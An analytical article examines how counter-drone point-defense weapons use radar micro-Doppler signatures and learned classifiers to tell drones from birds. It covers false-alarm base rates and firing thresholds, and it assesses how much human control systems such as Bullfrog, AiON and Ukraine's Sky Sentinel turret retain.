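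The Red Sea offers the weakest support for the idea that drones defeat close-in weapons. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) confirms that on January 30, 2024, the destroyer used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, identifies it as a cruise missile, the kind of target engineers wrote Phalanx's rules for. Drones mainly strained the outer defenses. In RUSI's *How US warships are shooting down Houthi drones in the Red Sea* (2023), the naval analyst Sidharth Kaushal notes that destroyers protect a wide area with missiles, and that each ship carries a limited number. A commander who runs short of missiles has to rely more on the gun.

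### Remedies that need no learned classifier

Engineers can get more information from the radar without machine learning, and the most promising source is a drone's propellers. Radar measures speed from the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when an object moves toward or away from the antenna. Spinning propeller blades add rapid frequency changes to those caused by the drone's body, a pattern that engineers call micro-Doppler. The tip of a blade of length L, turning at Ω radians per second, moves at L × Ω. For a 12-centimeter blade turning 100 times a second, that is about 75 meters per second, even if the drone is hovering.

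A 2025 Russian patent uses this effect to make a system built for missiles work against drones. UAS Vision's *Russian Patent for Active Protection Systems to FPV-Type Drone Threats* describes a radar filter that passes only echoes from objects moving faster than about 20 meters per second. A drone's blades move fast enough to pass the filter even when its body is too slow. The radar regularly switches from searching for missiles at long range to searching for drones at shorter range. After it finds a drone, the computer calculates the drone's speed from successive positions instead of using the unreliable Doppler reading. It then predicts the drone's path and fires as it would at a rocket. Engineers wrote all of these steps in advance. Russian media link the patent to Arena-M, though the patent does not name it.

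If that link is right, the combat over Dobropillia shows that systems using written rules can detect drones, at least sometimes. That is an improvement on the failure reported in Militarnyi's *Russia Fails to Adapt Arena-M Active Protection System to Intercept FPV Drones*. In that article, the Russian analyst Viktor Murakhovsky said Arena-M's radar could not pick small plastic drones out of ground clutter. The historian Andrey Tarasenko doubted that explanation, since any drone that threatens a tank carries a warhead containing metal.

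Sources disagree about how well propeller echoes separate drones from birds. *An Overview of Cellular ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV* calls the two signatures fairly distinct if the radar can measure frequency finely enough. UAS Vision warns that birds, windblown debris and civilian quadcopters could all trigger the Russian method. They can both be right, because measuring frequency finely requires observing the target for longer, and a tank's radar has little time to do that. A filter that only checks for fast-moving parts also uses much less of the signature than a full analysis.

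In *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements*, Rai, Alex and Chattopadhyay (2026) estimate drones' blade length and rotation speed from fewer radar measurements than usual, then apply simple decision rules to the results. In simulation, the rules identified how drones were flying with 97 percent accuracy, but the task did not include telling drones from birds. Even perfect propeller detection would leave civilian and friendly quadcopters inside the envelope.

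Friendly drones could identify themselves by answering a coded radio query, and the weapon would hold fire on any drone that answered correctly. But an object that doesn't answer could still be a bird, a civilian drone without the equipment, or a friendly drone whose radio is jammed or broken. Answering can also reveal the drone's position, and an enemy who copied the code could fly drones through the defense.

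The remaining option is to divide targets by speed, leaving fast ones to the computer and slow ones to an operator. Phalanx crews already do something similar when they use the infrared camera to inspect helicopters and slow aircraft. Arena-M's commander instead switches the system on only when reconnaissance or a drone detector gives warning, according to a Russian account of crew training reported by Euromaidan Press (2026). This keeps the system from firing at birds for most of the day, but it also misses any drone that arrives without warning.

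For a lone drone in daylight, the best of these remedies is probably to have the operator decide, because this keeps the old envelope intact and the drone is slow enough to leave time for a decision. The operator needs a strong zoom and a radar or other sensor to point it, since a 30-centimeter drone at 600 meters looks as small as a 1-millimeter dot seen from 2 meters away. The August strike in Lebanon came at about 2:30 in the morning, when an ordinary camera would have been of little use. If six drones come at once, the operator has to let the computer choose some of the targets or accept that some drones will get through.

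## How does a learned classifier recognise a drone?

The Russian patent uses propeller echoes only as a trigger, so any object with parts that move fast enough passes the filter. The echoes also depend on the number, length and rotation speed of the blades, which a learned classifier can use to separate drones from birds. Most published radar work starts from these echoes, though some researchers use flight paths or camera images instead.

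### From an echo to a picture

*Assessing the Reliability of Micro-Doppler Spectrogram Classification from the DIAT-μSAT JPEG Archive* (Karahan and Şanlıöz, 2026) gives the Doppler shift of a moving part's echo as 2v/λ, where v is the part's speed toward the radar and λ is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimeters, a drone approaching at 10 meters per second shifts the echo by about 670 hertz. The tip of a propeller blade moving at 75 meters per second, as in the earlier example, shifts it by up to 5,000 hertz, upward as the blade swings toward the radar and downward as it swings away. Both shifts are tiny compared with the radar's own frequency of 10 billion hertz.

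The resulting micro-Doppler signature depends on how long the radar measures. If it measures for less than one turn of the rotor, the blades appear as separate flashes or a wavy trace (White, Jahangir and colleagues, 2023, *Urban Bird-Drone Classification with Synthetic Micro-Doppler Spectrograms*). Over many turns, they merge into evenly spaced lines on both sides of the drone body's frequency. The gap between lines is the number of blades times the rotation rate.

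*Second-Order Characterization of Micro Doppler Radar Signatures of Drone Swarms* (Westerkam, Damkjær and colleagues, 2025) models a drone with two-bladed rotors that turn 83 times a second, each blade 21 centimeters long. This puts the lines in the radar spectrum about 167 hertz apart. The blade tips move at 110 meters per second, which at a 3-centimeter wavelength gives a maximum Doppler shift of about 7,300 hertz, enough for about 44 lines on each side.

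That model leaves out noise and background echoes, and real signatures are much less detailed. Vovchuk, Torgovitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Drone Carry-on Weight and Wind Flow Assessment via Micro-Doppler Analysis*, measured a small DJI Mini 2 drone hovering in an echo-free chamber and could make out only one line, at about 340 hertz. A load of 120 grams made the rotors spin faster and moved the line to 430 hertz, so a drone carrying a grenade has a different signature from the same drone flying empty. In a wind tunnel the line split in two, because the drone leaned into the wind and its front and rear rotors turned at different speeds.

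Beating wings also produce a micro-Doppler signal, but it varies much more slowly. In half a second, a radar records about four wing beats from a bird and at least 80 rotor cycles from a drone, according to *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar*. So a short measurement is enough to detect a rotor but gives little information about a wing.

Software turns the signal into an image called a spectrogram. It cuts the signal into short overlapping pieces, calculates the strength of each frequency in each piece, and sets the results side by side. Time runs from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and brightness shows strength. On the radar that White and colleagues used, a large drone appears as a bright line with fainter parallel lines on either side, while a bird usually appears as a single line.

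The fainter lines disappear first as distance increases. Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar*, report that rotor echoes can be 15 to 20 decibels weaker than the body's echo, or about a thirtieth to a hundredth as strong. Detection range varies with the fourth root of a target's echo strength at a given distance, so a radar that can just detect the body at 3 kilometers would lose the rotors at around 1 kilometer. Yerushalimov, Vovchuk and colleagues (2026), in *μDopplerTag*, also put the usual limit for plastic blades at about 1 kilometer. That is far enough to protect a tank but slightly short of Phalanx's maximum effective range. Blade guards can hide the rotors at any distance, and roof fans, generators and air conditioners produce similar lines.

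### From a picture to a score

*FMCW Radar Micro-Doppler UAV Classification via Compact Depthwise CNN* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the full process of turning a radar echo into a label. The software converts 256 successive radar sweeps, lasting 77 milliseconds in total, into a spectrogram of 224 by 224 pixels. It then derives two more images from the spectrogram. One removes whatever stays constant in each frequency row, such as the steady echo from the body, and the other highlights changes from one moment to the next, such as blade flashes. All three images go into a convolutional neural network, a type of software widely used to recognize images.

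The network consists of layers of filters. Each filter is a small grid of numbers that the software slides across the image, and it gives a high output wherever the image matches its pattern. Early layers typically respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to combinations of them, such as a stack of parallel lines. The last layer produces one raw number z for each class. A standard formula converts these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

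score for class k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z) over all classes)

If the raw numbers are 3.5 for "drone", 0 for "bird" and 0 for "aircraft", the scores are 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03. These three scores must add up to 1 even when the object is a balloon or a plastic bag, which belongs to none of the classes.

Before training, the numbers in the filters are random and the scores are useless. The training software runs labeled images through the network and calculates a penalty for each, usually the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. A score of 0.9 for the correct class gives a penalty of 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3. The software then works out how the penalty would change if each number were a little higher or lower, and moves every number slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. Yang and colleagues' network has 52,918 such numbers, which is small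 by current standards. They trained it on 1,800 spectrograms, going through the whole set 20 times, and by the end it labeled every training image correctly. They still needed recordings that had not been used in training to measure how well it worked.

Labeled examples are hard to get, especially for birds. Researchers can fly a drone past the radar and know what it was, but they need a camera or some other means to identify a wild bird. Some teams therefore simulate part of the data. White and colleagues trained one network on real drone spectrograms and others on simulated ones, then tested them all on real recordings from two radars overlooking Birmingham, England. The network trained on real data was right 89.7 percent of the time, and the best network trained on simulated data was right 86.6 percent of the time. The simulated data gave results this close only when the simulation used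 rotor speeds recorded in real flights. In *AirGuard*, Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026) both trained and tested a network on 237,600 simulated images, so their results depend on how realistic the simulation is.

### Flight paths and cameras

A radar that sweeps past a target too quickly to resolve its rotors still produces a track, which can help a classifier tell drones from birds. *Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each object with 15 quantities, taken from its first five radar detections. Eight come straight from the radar, including distance, altitude, speed and echo strength. The software calculates the other seven, such as changes in speed and altitude and how abruptly the acceleration changes. The network considers all these quantities together, including how they change from one detection to the next,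 whereas fixed rules could test them one at a time.

Ahmad and colleagues warn that a classifier relying on measurements of movement alone may perform poorly because drones and birds move so similarly. They also describe longer flight patterns, such as the hexagons and straight legs that mission-planning software produces. These patterns may help an airport identify drones, but a point defense rarely has time to wait for them to emerge.

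Cameras provide shape, which radar mostly lacks, but a small target may fill too few pixels. A 30-centimeter drone at 600 meters spans only one or two pixels in a high-definition image with a 40-degree field of view. Narrowing the view to 1 degree raises that to about 55. In the systems that Ahmad and colleagues describe, radar finds the object and directs a high-resolution camera to confirm what it is.

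Infrared cameras work in the dark, but fog, rain and snow can still obscure the picture. The background also affects how well a detector works. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of drone-detection methods, lists one camera-based detector's scores on three collections of drone images. A score of 1 would mean that it found every drone with no false detections. It scored 0.970 on one collection, 0.678 on another and 0.498 on the third, called Drone-vs-Bird.

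Designers can combine sensors in two main ways. They can feed radar and camera data into one network, which can pick up relationships between the two signals but needs training examples that both sensors recorded at the same time. They can also give each sensor its own classifier and merge the scores. This is easier to inspect, because an operator can see when the radar classifier has classified an object as a drone and the camera classifier has classified it as a bird.

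### What published tests have found

Published accuracies range from below 80 percent to above 98 percent, mostly because the tasks differ. *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar* (Liyanage, Kurukulasuriya and colleagues, 2026) covers the hard task of detecting a drone behind a wall, a door or a metal cabinet. The software determined whether one of five drones was present with 86.11 percent accuracy. But the tests included both blocked and clear views, and the paper gives detection rates behind obstacles for only three of the five drones, ranging from 81 to 95 percent. With a clear view, the software detected the smallest drone only 60 percent of the time. All the drones stayed still while their propellers turned, and the radar was designed for distances of up to 30 meters.

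The figures in that paper are also not quite consistent. The network reportedly recognized 87 percent of drone samples and 80 percent of the others. For the overall accuracy to be 86.11 percent, drones would have to make up most of the test set. More than 95 percent of the network's "drone" labels would then be correct, but the paper gives 81 percent.

The table compares this study with three others from 2026.

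| Study | Radar and distance | Targets | Samples | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liyanage and colleagues | 2.47 GHz, up to 30 m | Five stationary drones, or no drone | Total not given | Split not given | 86.11% correct |
| Yang and colleagues | K-band, 8–12 m | Six drone types, no birds | 1,800 training and 900 test images per round | Whole recordings kept out of training | 98.36% correct |
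| Tong and colleagues | Military Ku-band, at least 2 km for a small drone | Several DJI and Yuneec drones, and wild birds | 9,338 training and 611 test tracks | Split fixed in advance by the project's supervisors | 80% of drones found; 3.15% of birds mislabeled |
| Karahan and Şanlıöz | 10 GHz, distance unknown | Rotors, a quadcopter and a robotic bird | 4,849 images | Random images, then the last files in each class | 97.71%, then 88.64% |

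Tong and colleagues' test is the closest to what a weapon would face, because it used a military radar and wild birds. It also has the weakest result. The network found 32 of 40 drones but labeled 18 of 571 birds as drones, so 18 of its 50 "drone" labels were wrong. With only 40 drones in the test, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 65 and 90 percent. Older methods still did worse. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many simple decision trees, found 20 of the drones from the same measurements, although it mislabeled only two birds.

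A classifier's test score can depend as much on how researchers divide their data as on the network. A radar recording yields hundreds of nearly identical images. If some go into training and others into the test, the network can score well by recognizing the recording instead of the drone. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) measures this effect on a public collection of drone radio signals. When segments of the same recording appeared in both training and test, a classifier scored 0.74 out of 1 at telling two drone models apart. The score fell to 0.46, no better than guessing, when the test used only recordings absent from training.

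Karahan and Şanlıöz found a smaller drop in performance with their radar images when they tested on the last files in each class instead of a random selection. They could not establish the cause, because the archive does not record when or how each image was made. They checked whether it mattered that all the robotic-bird images were half the width and height of the rest, but equalizing the sizes made almost no difference to the results.

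Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping whole recordings apart, but all six drone types appeared in training, always within 12 meters of the radar. They then repeated the experiment with recordings made at other radar settings. Average accuracy fell only to 96.91 percent, but in one round the network misclassified about 40 percent of the images of a DJI Mavic 2 as a DJI Phantom. In a weapon, this error would be harmless if both drones were hostile but serious if one belonged to friendly troops.

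Holding out recordings in this way still does not test the classifier on a new drone model in a new place. Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026), who work on detecting drones by the sound of their propellers, call performance on unfamiliar drones, surroundings and recording equipment a central challenge. Performance in unfamiliar conditions also affects whether anyone can predict what a weapon with such a classifier will fire at.

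Signal strength accounts for much of the remaining variation. *Data-driven classification approaches for radar bird-drone surveillance* is a thesis based on 564 drone flights and 932 bird tracks over Birmingham, at up to 5 kilometers. It reports more than 98 percent accuracy for drones whose rotors showed up on radar and about 90 percent for those whose rotors did not. Mustafa, Liaquat and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Level Robustness of Physics-Guided Micro-Doppler Descriptors*, likewise question the reliability of micro-Doppler when the signal is weak and training data are scarce. A point defense has an advantage because it deals with drones at hundreds of meters rather than 5 kilometers.

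### Where to set the firing threshold

The system treats an object as a threat only if its "drone" score reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. Raising the threshold reduces false engagements but causes more missed threats, and lowering it does the reverse. In the illustration below, 1,000 birds and two hostile drones pass the weapon each day. The detection and false-alarm rates are invented.

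| Threshold | Drones detected | Birds labeled as drones | Alarms per day | Share of alarms that are drones | Drones missed in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99% | 5% | 52 | 4% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 95% | 1% | 12 | 16% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 80% | 0.1% | 2.6 | 62% | 40 |

A better classifier lowers both error rates, but for any given classifier, the threshold for firing should depend on how much harm each mistake does. Let p be the probability that an object is a drone, M the harm from missing a drone and F the harm from firing at something harmless. Firing is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or when p exceeds F / (F + M). If missing a drone is nine times as bad as shooting a bird, the gun should fire at anything with more than a 10 percent chance of being a drone. If friendly infantry are close to the tank and firing at something harmless is nine times as bad as missing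 a drone, the threshold rises to 90 percent. The network cannot supply M and F, which are judgments about lives and ammunition and change with the situation.

The formula also needs a true probability, and the network's score may not be one. Engineers check this by comparing scores with results. Among all objects that score about 0.9, roughly 90 percent should be labelled correctly. For one of Karahan and Şanlıöz's networks, the winning score differed from actual accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, and a standard correction slightly increased the gap.

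### Why most alarms can be false

The middle row of the table looks wrong at first, since a classifier that detects 95 percent of drones and mislabels only 1 percent of birds seems very accurate. But 1 percent of 1,000 birds is 10 false alarms, and 95 percent of two drones is 1.9 real ones. Of about 12 alarms a day, only 1.9, or 16 percent, are drones. In general, with D drones, B birds, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f:

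share of alarms that are drones = dD / (dD + fB)

When birds outnumber drones 500 to 1, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms caused by drones only from 16 to 17 percent. For drones to cause half the alarms, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.19 percent.

Published results can look better than performance in the field because drones make up a much larger share of the test sets. Tong and colleagues' test set had one drone for every 14 birds, and 64 percent of their network's "drone" labels were correct. With the same error rates but two drones for every 1,000 birds, only about 5 percent of those labels would be correct.

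A classifier's scores need to be adjusted for the ratio of birds to drones where it is used. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of each gives a distant speck a "drone" score of 0.94, and that the score is accurate for that mix. The odds are then about 16 to 1 in favor of a drone. Where there are 500 birds for every drone, the odds fall to about 1 to 32, a probability of 3 percent, which an operator who sees 0.94 on a screen is unlikely to guess.

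The example's figure of a thousand birds a day is low. Ahmad and colleagues report that a drone-surveillance radar in Britain and France averaged 6,500 to 11,200 tracks an hour, depending on the site, nearly all from birds, cars, people and other non-drone objects. A classifier with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 65 to 110 false alarms an hour.

That radar, however, covers about 44 square kilometers and tracks several hundred objects at any moment. If they were spread evenly, dozens would be within Phalanx's reach, a circle of 7 square kilometers, but there would usually be none within 50 meters of a tank. The base-rate problem is therefore much worse for a long-range gun than for an active protection system. It eases during an attack, when drones may outnumber the birds nearby. A false alarm becomes a false engagement only if the weapon fires without a further check.

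### What a second look adds

A radar keeps measuring an object after the first label, so the system can wait for several labels before it acts. Suppose it takes three labels and goes with the majority. If the errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would drop from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent, because at least two of the three labels would have to be wrong. Detection would rise from 95 to 99.3 percent, and the share of alarms that are drones would rise from 16 to 87 percent.

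Errors on successive looks are rarely independent, because whatever caused the first error is usually still there. A gull gliding in a straight line keeps gliding, and guards that hide a drone's blades still hide them on the next look. Suppose that of the ten birds mislabeled each day, eight resemble drones on every look and two are chance errors. Three looks remove the two chance errors but not the other eight, so about 20 percent of alarms are drones, hardly better than with one look.

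Yang and colleagues' results fit this second picture. Their classifier labeled single images correctly 98.36 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over three images would have been right about 99.9 percent of the time. But averaging the raw outputs from three neighboring images gave only 98.62 percent, and using up to nine added very little. The images came from the same recording, with the same drone at roughly the same distance and angle. The averaging also used images from after the moment being classified, which a weapon would have to wait for.

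Waiting for more detections can use up most of the time available. Tong and colleagues' radar scans once every two seconds, so their five detections take 10 seconds, during which a drone flying at 30 meters per second covers 300 meters. In the earlier example, a drone detected at 600 meters left 17 seconds to act, so ten detections, which would take 20 seconds, would come too late. The detection rate was 80 percent with five detections, 84 percent with ten and 77 percent with 15. Fewer drones stayed in view for the longer tracks, so these percentages work out to 32 of 40, 31 of 37 and 27 of 35 drones. The differences amount to a few drones and do not show that longer tracks help or hurt.

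A faster radar shortens the wait, but it also makes successive looks more alike. A different sensor, such as a camera, is more likely to make different mistakes. A gliding gull that resembles a drone on radar has visible wings in a camera image. If the two classifiers' errors were independent and each had a 1 percent false-alarm rate, requiring both to report a drone would cut the rate to 0.01 percent. It would also reduce detection from 95 percent for each classifier to about 90 percent for the pair. In fog, the camera cannot confirm anything, so the weapon would have to hold its fire or rely on the radar alone.

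## Which systems are getting learned classifiers, and what may the classifier decide?

The harm a classifier's mistakes can do depends on what the weapon does with its labels. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 birds and two hostile drones pass a weapon each day, and the software detects 95 percent of the drones and mislabels 1 percent of the birds. Engineers could connect that software to a gun in four ways:

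- It alerts an operator. The operator gets about 12 alarms a day, checks each one on a camera and dismisses the ten that are birds.
- It ranks targets. A mislabeled bird moves up the list and costs the operator a few seconds.
- It blocks shots. Fixed rules or a person pick the target, and the gun holds fire if the classifier labels it a bird. The classifier can never cause a shot, but it lets one drone in 20 through.
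- It selects targets, and the gun engages them by itself. The gun fires at ten birds a day.

The table sorts the main systems by role and shows how far each has got.

| System | Role of the recognition software | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| American remote-controlled gun station (CROWS) | Alerts the operator | Pentagon sought suppliers in 2026 |
| Unnamed Ukrainian turret | Proposes a target; the operator confirms | In combat |
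| Bullfrog, an American machine-gun turret | Proposes a target; accounts of the operator's role differ | In U.S. Army and Navy use; Marine prototype contract |
| AiON, control software for the planned Raid Hunter gun | Advises operators; can also run whole engagements | Software tested; gun still a concept |
| Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian machine-gun turret | Selects targets, apparently without approval for each | In combat |
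| Edda, an American shotgun turret | Finds and tracks targets; the operator's role is not public | In testing |
| Trophy | Maker claims a part in classifying threats and deciding to fire | System in service; AI advertised |
| Iron Fist, an Israeli active protection system | None documented | Drone interception tested |
| Hanwha's next active protection system | New software of an undisclosed kind | Tests due in 2027 |
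| Phalanx | None documented | In service |
| CIWS-II, a South Korean naval gun | None documented | Service planned by 2030 |

### Software that finds the target for a gunner

The Defense Innovation Unit's 2026 solicitation, which supplied the distances and speeds used earlier, is the most detailed public statement of what the American military wants. Its first part concerns the Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station (CROWS), a gun on a vehicle's roof that a soldier inside aims and fires using a screen. The Pentagon wants to add aided target recognition (AiTR), software that detects and labels possible targets while the operator decides whether to fire. The software should help the operator tell threats from non-threats, do less work and fire the first shot sooner.

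It has to do this mostly with passive sensors, such as cameras, which emit nothing an enemy could detect. A single camera gives direction but not distance, so the solicitation also permits short bursts of active ranging. The software must work whether the vehicle is parked or moving, in natural and man-made clutter, and despite muzzle flash and the shaking of the gun. It must work by day and "preferably" at night, which is a weak requirement because drones also attack at night, as the August strike in Lebanon showed.

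The solicitation gives figures for distance and speed but none for errors. Its request that vendors minimize false positives includes no maximum hourly rate and doesn't specify the background against which to count them. A vendor could meet that wording with a classifier that works well over a firing range but raises a false alarm every few minutes near a landfill full of gulls. The planned live-fire demonstrations may not expose this problem, because they mainly test whether the system can find and hit drones launched by the organizers.

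If the recognition software fails or degrades, the gun must return to normal operation with no loss of performance. CROWS can meet this requirement easily because soldiers already use it without such software, but a tank's active protection system has no gunner to fall back on. The requirement also helps only with failures that someone notices. A self-check would not detect an error such as giving a gull a "drone" score of 0.94.

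The solicitation lists drones as the first priority and vehicles and "man-sized targets" as a secondary focus. Soldiers can already fire CROWS at people, so the gun's possible targets stay the same. But the software would look for and mark people as well as objects, which matters for the rules on autonomous weapons.

The first part of the solicitation requires a human in the loop. The second part, which covers new or heavily modified gun stations, keeps the same criteria and adds the ability to turn all the way round, aim straight up and engage several targets. The solicitation does not explain how one person could approve several engagements quickly enough to stop a group of drones. A third part covers hand-held weapons, for which the soldier picks the target and the technology steers the aim or the bullet.

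Some of the software now going into these guns helps them hit drones but does not recognize targets, so it doesn't change how the gun or its operator decides what is a drone. In April 2026 the U.S. Army tested a CROWS with a program called SWAT-FC (Simultaneous Weapon Autonomy Technology for Fire Control) and announced the results in June. Sampson (2026) reports in *US Army tests fire control software that helps moving vehicles kill drones* that the system tracks and hits small drones while the vehicle is moving. Army engineers adapted the program from one for a scout helicopter. The announcement does not give the number of drones destroyed or describe a classifier. As publicly described, the program improves the gunner's aim, despite the word "autonomy" in its name.

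Ukraine has gone further by using in combat a turret that detects and tracks drones and analyzes their flight paths. The operator confirms the strike by pressing a button. Defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced the turret in May 2026. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered turret that can shoot down FPVs* (2026), soldiers of the K-2 Brigade used it first, and more than ten frontline units now have it. It can engage fiber-optic drones, which jamming cannot stop. The article gives no figures for hits, misses or false alarms.

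This is close to the button-pressing that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots considers too little control. Whether the button is a real check depends on what the operator sees. An operator with a sharp camera image and several seconds can recognize a gull, but one who sees only a box on a screen and the word "drone" can judge only by the classifier's label.

### Who fires Bullfrog?

Bullfrog is the best-documented American turret of this kind, but public accounts disagree on the most important point. Its maker, Allen Control Systems, mounts an ordinary machine gun on a motorized base with cameras and software that finds, tracks and aims at drones. The version with the M240 machine gun weighs 300 pounds without ammunition and has an effective range of about 800 meters.

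In July 2026 Allen Control Systems announced that the Marine Corps had chosen Bullfrog for L-MADIS, a drone defense that is carried on two small all-terrain vehicles and relies mainly on jamming. Sampson (2026), in *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*, reports that the Army and Navy already use Bullfrog. According to the press text in Frag Out! Magazine's *Allen Control Systems Selected for USMC Ground Based Air Defense Program*, the Marine deal is a prototype agreement, so the Corps has not yet committed to buying Bullfrog in quantity. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) puts the deal's initial value at $6.2 million.

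TechSpot also reports that Bullfrog presents each target to an operator, who must approve the shot. But Sengupta's *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE* describes the system as fully autonomous, with a human "on the loop" to supervise it. The Firearm Blog's *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense* lists autonomous and semi-autonomous modes and says that an operator authorizes every engagement in both.

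The writers may be using the terms loosely. Or Bullfrog may be able to fire without approval, and American users may have chosen not to let it, as the buyers of DODAAM's sentry gun did. If so, the classifier's role is a setting, and an army could switch from approving shots to watching them without retraining the software or buying new hardware. South Korea or the United Arab Emirates could then choose differently from the Marines.

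TechSpot claims that Bullfrog can target people, based on company footage in which the turret switches from objects in the air to targets on the ground. The outlet saw no sign of software that would prevent the turret from picking out a person, but such a safeguard would be hard to see in a promotional video, so this is weak evidence that none exists. The ability is plausible because public collections of labeled photographs contain very large numbers of people, which makes "person" one of the easiest classes to train. None of the accounts shows that the Marines intend to use Bullfrog against people.

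Bullfrog's performance figures come from the company. Defense and Munitions, a trade magazine, carries its account of Project Convergence, an Army exercise in which Bullfrog hit all seven drones that came within range. The account omits how many other objects were in the sky and whether the software mislabeled any. The company also says that more than 40 soldiers qualified on the system in under 30 minutes. That is a selling point for a gun that aims itself, but half an hour is not long to learn what the classifier's mistakes look like if catching them is the operator's main job.

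Allen Control Systems claims a cost per kill as low as $10. If that is roughly right, ammunition use should hardly affect the choice of firing threshold. A machine gun that shoots at a bird wastes a handful of bullets, a much smaller loss than one of a tank's few interceptors. The harm from a false engagement then depends almost entirely on what else the bullets might hit, which is a reason to set the threshold high near friendly troops and low in an empty field.

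### Ranking targets and blocking shots

The two middle roles appear much less often in public documents. Ranking by time to impact needs no classifier. A classifier could improve the ranking by separating armed drones from decoys, which Russia sends in large numbers. When there are more drones than the weapon can stop, the ranking determines which ones get through.

Northrop Grumman's AiON, control software that connects sensors and weapons at one or more sites, comes closest to this role. UAS Vision's *Northrop Tackles Drone Threat with Next-Generation Technology* describes AiON's AI-assisted "decision aids" that help operators spot, assess and respond to threats, but does not specify whether those aids rank targets, label them or recommend a weapon.

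AiON will also control Raid Hunter, a 50-millimeter gun that Northrop announced in August 2026. The gun would fire guided ammunition, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Northrop introduces Raid Hunter for networked counter-UAS air defense*. Army Technology's *Northrop adapts 50mm Bushmaster in SHORAD concept* (2026) describes the whole system as a concept in which AiON would detect and respond to different classes of drone. No one has published a test of the gun and software together.

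Northrop Grumman has tested AiON separately, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. *Tackling the Drone Threat with Next Generation Technology* claims that the company demonstrated both decision aids and "full autonomous engagements", with perfect results in four engagements against a mix of real and simulated targets. With so few engagements, even a system that succeeded only half the time would get a perfect result in about one of every 16 such tests.

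The same release mentions "friendly air track avoidance", the closest feature in these documents to a classifier that blocks shots, though it could work without one. If friendly aircraft report their positions, the software can hold fire whenever a track comes within a preset distance of one of them. Phalanx crews do something similar when they load friendly flight paths. The release does not say that Northrop's version was trained on data.

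The difference between blocking and selecting can also be smaller than it looks. Suppose engineers lower a gun's minimum target speed to 5 meters per second and add a classifier that blocks fire at birds. The rules still formally select targets and the classifier only blocks fire, but the rules now admit nearly every bird in flight, so the classifier alone keeps the gun from shooting at them.

### Turrets that appear to fire by themselves

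Sky Sentinel, which defends Kyiv, is the fielded weapon most likely to select targets with learned software and fire on them without human approval. It is a turret with a heavy machine gun, a camera system and software written in Ukraine. An external radar gives it the direction to search. UNITED24 (2026), the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, reports more than 12 turrets in Kyiv and plans for eight more in the surrounding region.

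In October 2026 the air force spokesman, Yuri Ignat, said that the turrets had shot down Russian jet-powered drones, including the large Geran-5. He told AFP that the turrets use cameras and AI "to eliminate the human factor" (quoted in Ayobami, 2026, *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*). Defense Express, in *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI...*, explains this as automatic recognition and tracking, meant to reduce human error.

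Kabachynskyi's earlier article about the prototype, *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones?*, says that Sky Sentinel, given radar data, detects, tracks, calculates and fires "all on its own". By then a prototype had shot down four Shahed drones. In October 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones* says more cautiously that the operator "simply monitors the system" while the turret handles the aiming. Neither article states whether the crews in Kyiv must approve each engagement. The first describes what the turret can do, and the second would fit either arrangement. Both appeared in a news outlet affiliated with UNITED24, the platform that raised money for the turrets.

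The targets' speed makes it plausible that a person supervises the turret without approving each shot. The developers list targets flying at 200 to 800 kilometers per hour. The turret's range is a little over a kilometer, according to Ignat, and a drone flying at 400 kilometers per hour covers 1 kilometer in nine seconds. The turret needs part of that time to find the drone with its camera and turn the gun.

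Both articles emphasize that Sky Sentinel can tell a bird from a Shahed, but that is easy with targets this fast. Even the slowest speed on the developers' list is about 56 meters per second, far above a gull's, so a fixed minimum of 40 meters per second would exclude nearly all birds without any training data. The learned software probably matters more once the camera takes over from the radar, because it has to find the drone in the picture and keep the aim on it if a bird or a cloud edge crosses the view. The New Voice of Ukraine's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) quotes a reserve air force officer, Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, as saying that the radar holds a stable track and machine vision calculates where to aim.

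Telling a Russian drone from a Ukrainian aircraft is harder. UNITED24 Media lists planes and interceptor drones among Ukraine's other defenses, and some of them chase the same targets at similar speeds. None of these accounts explains how Sky Sentinel avoids hitting them. Commanders might keep friendly aircraft out of the system's zone, which is practical because the zone is small. Twelve turrets with a reach of 1 kilometer cover about 38 square kilometers, less than 5 percent of the city. Ukraine has also kept its airspace closed to civilian flights since 2022, so no airliner should be there.

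Officials have warned people in the city to stay away from windows while the turrets fire. Khrapchynskyi attributes the danger to falling wreckage and says that the guns fire only into the air at moving targets. Wreckage would fall whichever weapon hit the drone, but a turret that fired at a false target would send bullets over the city for no benefit.

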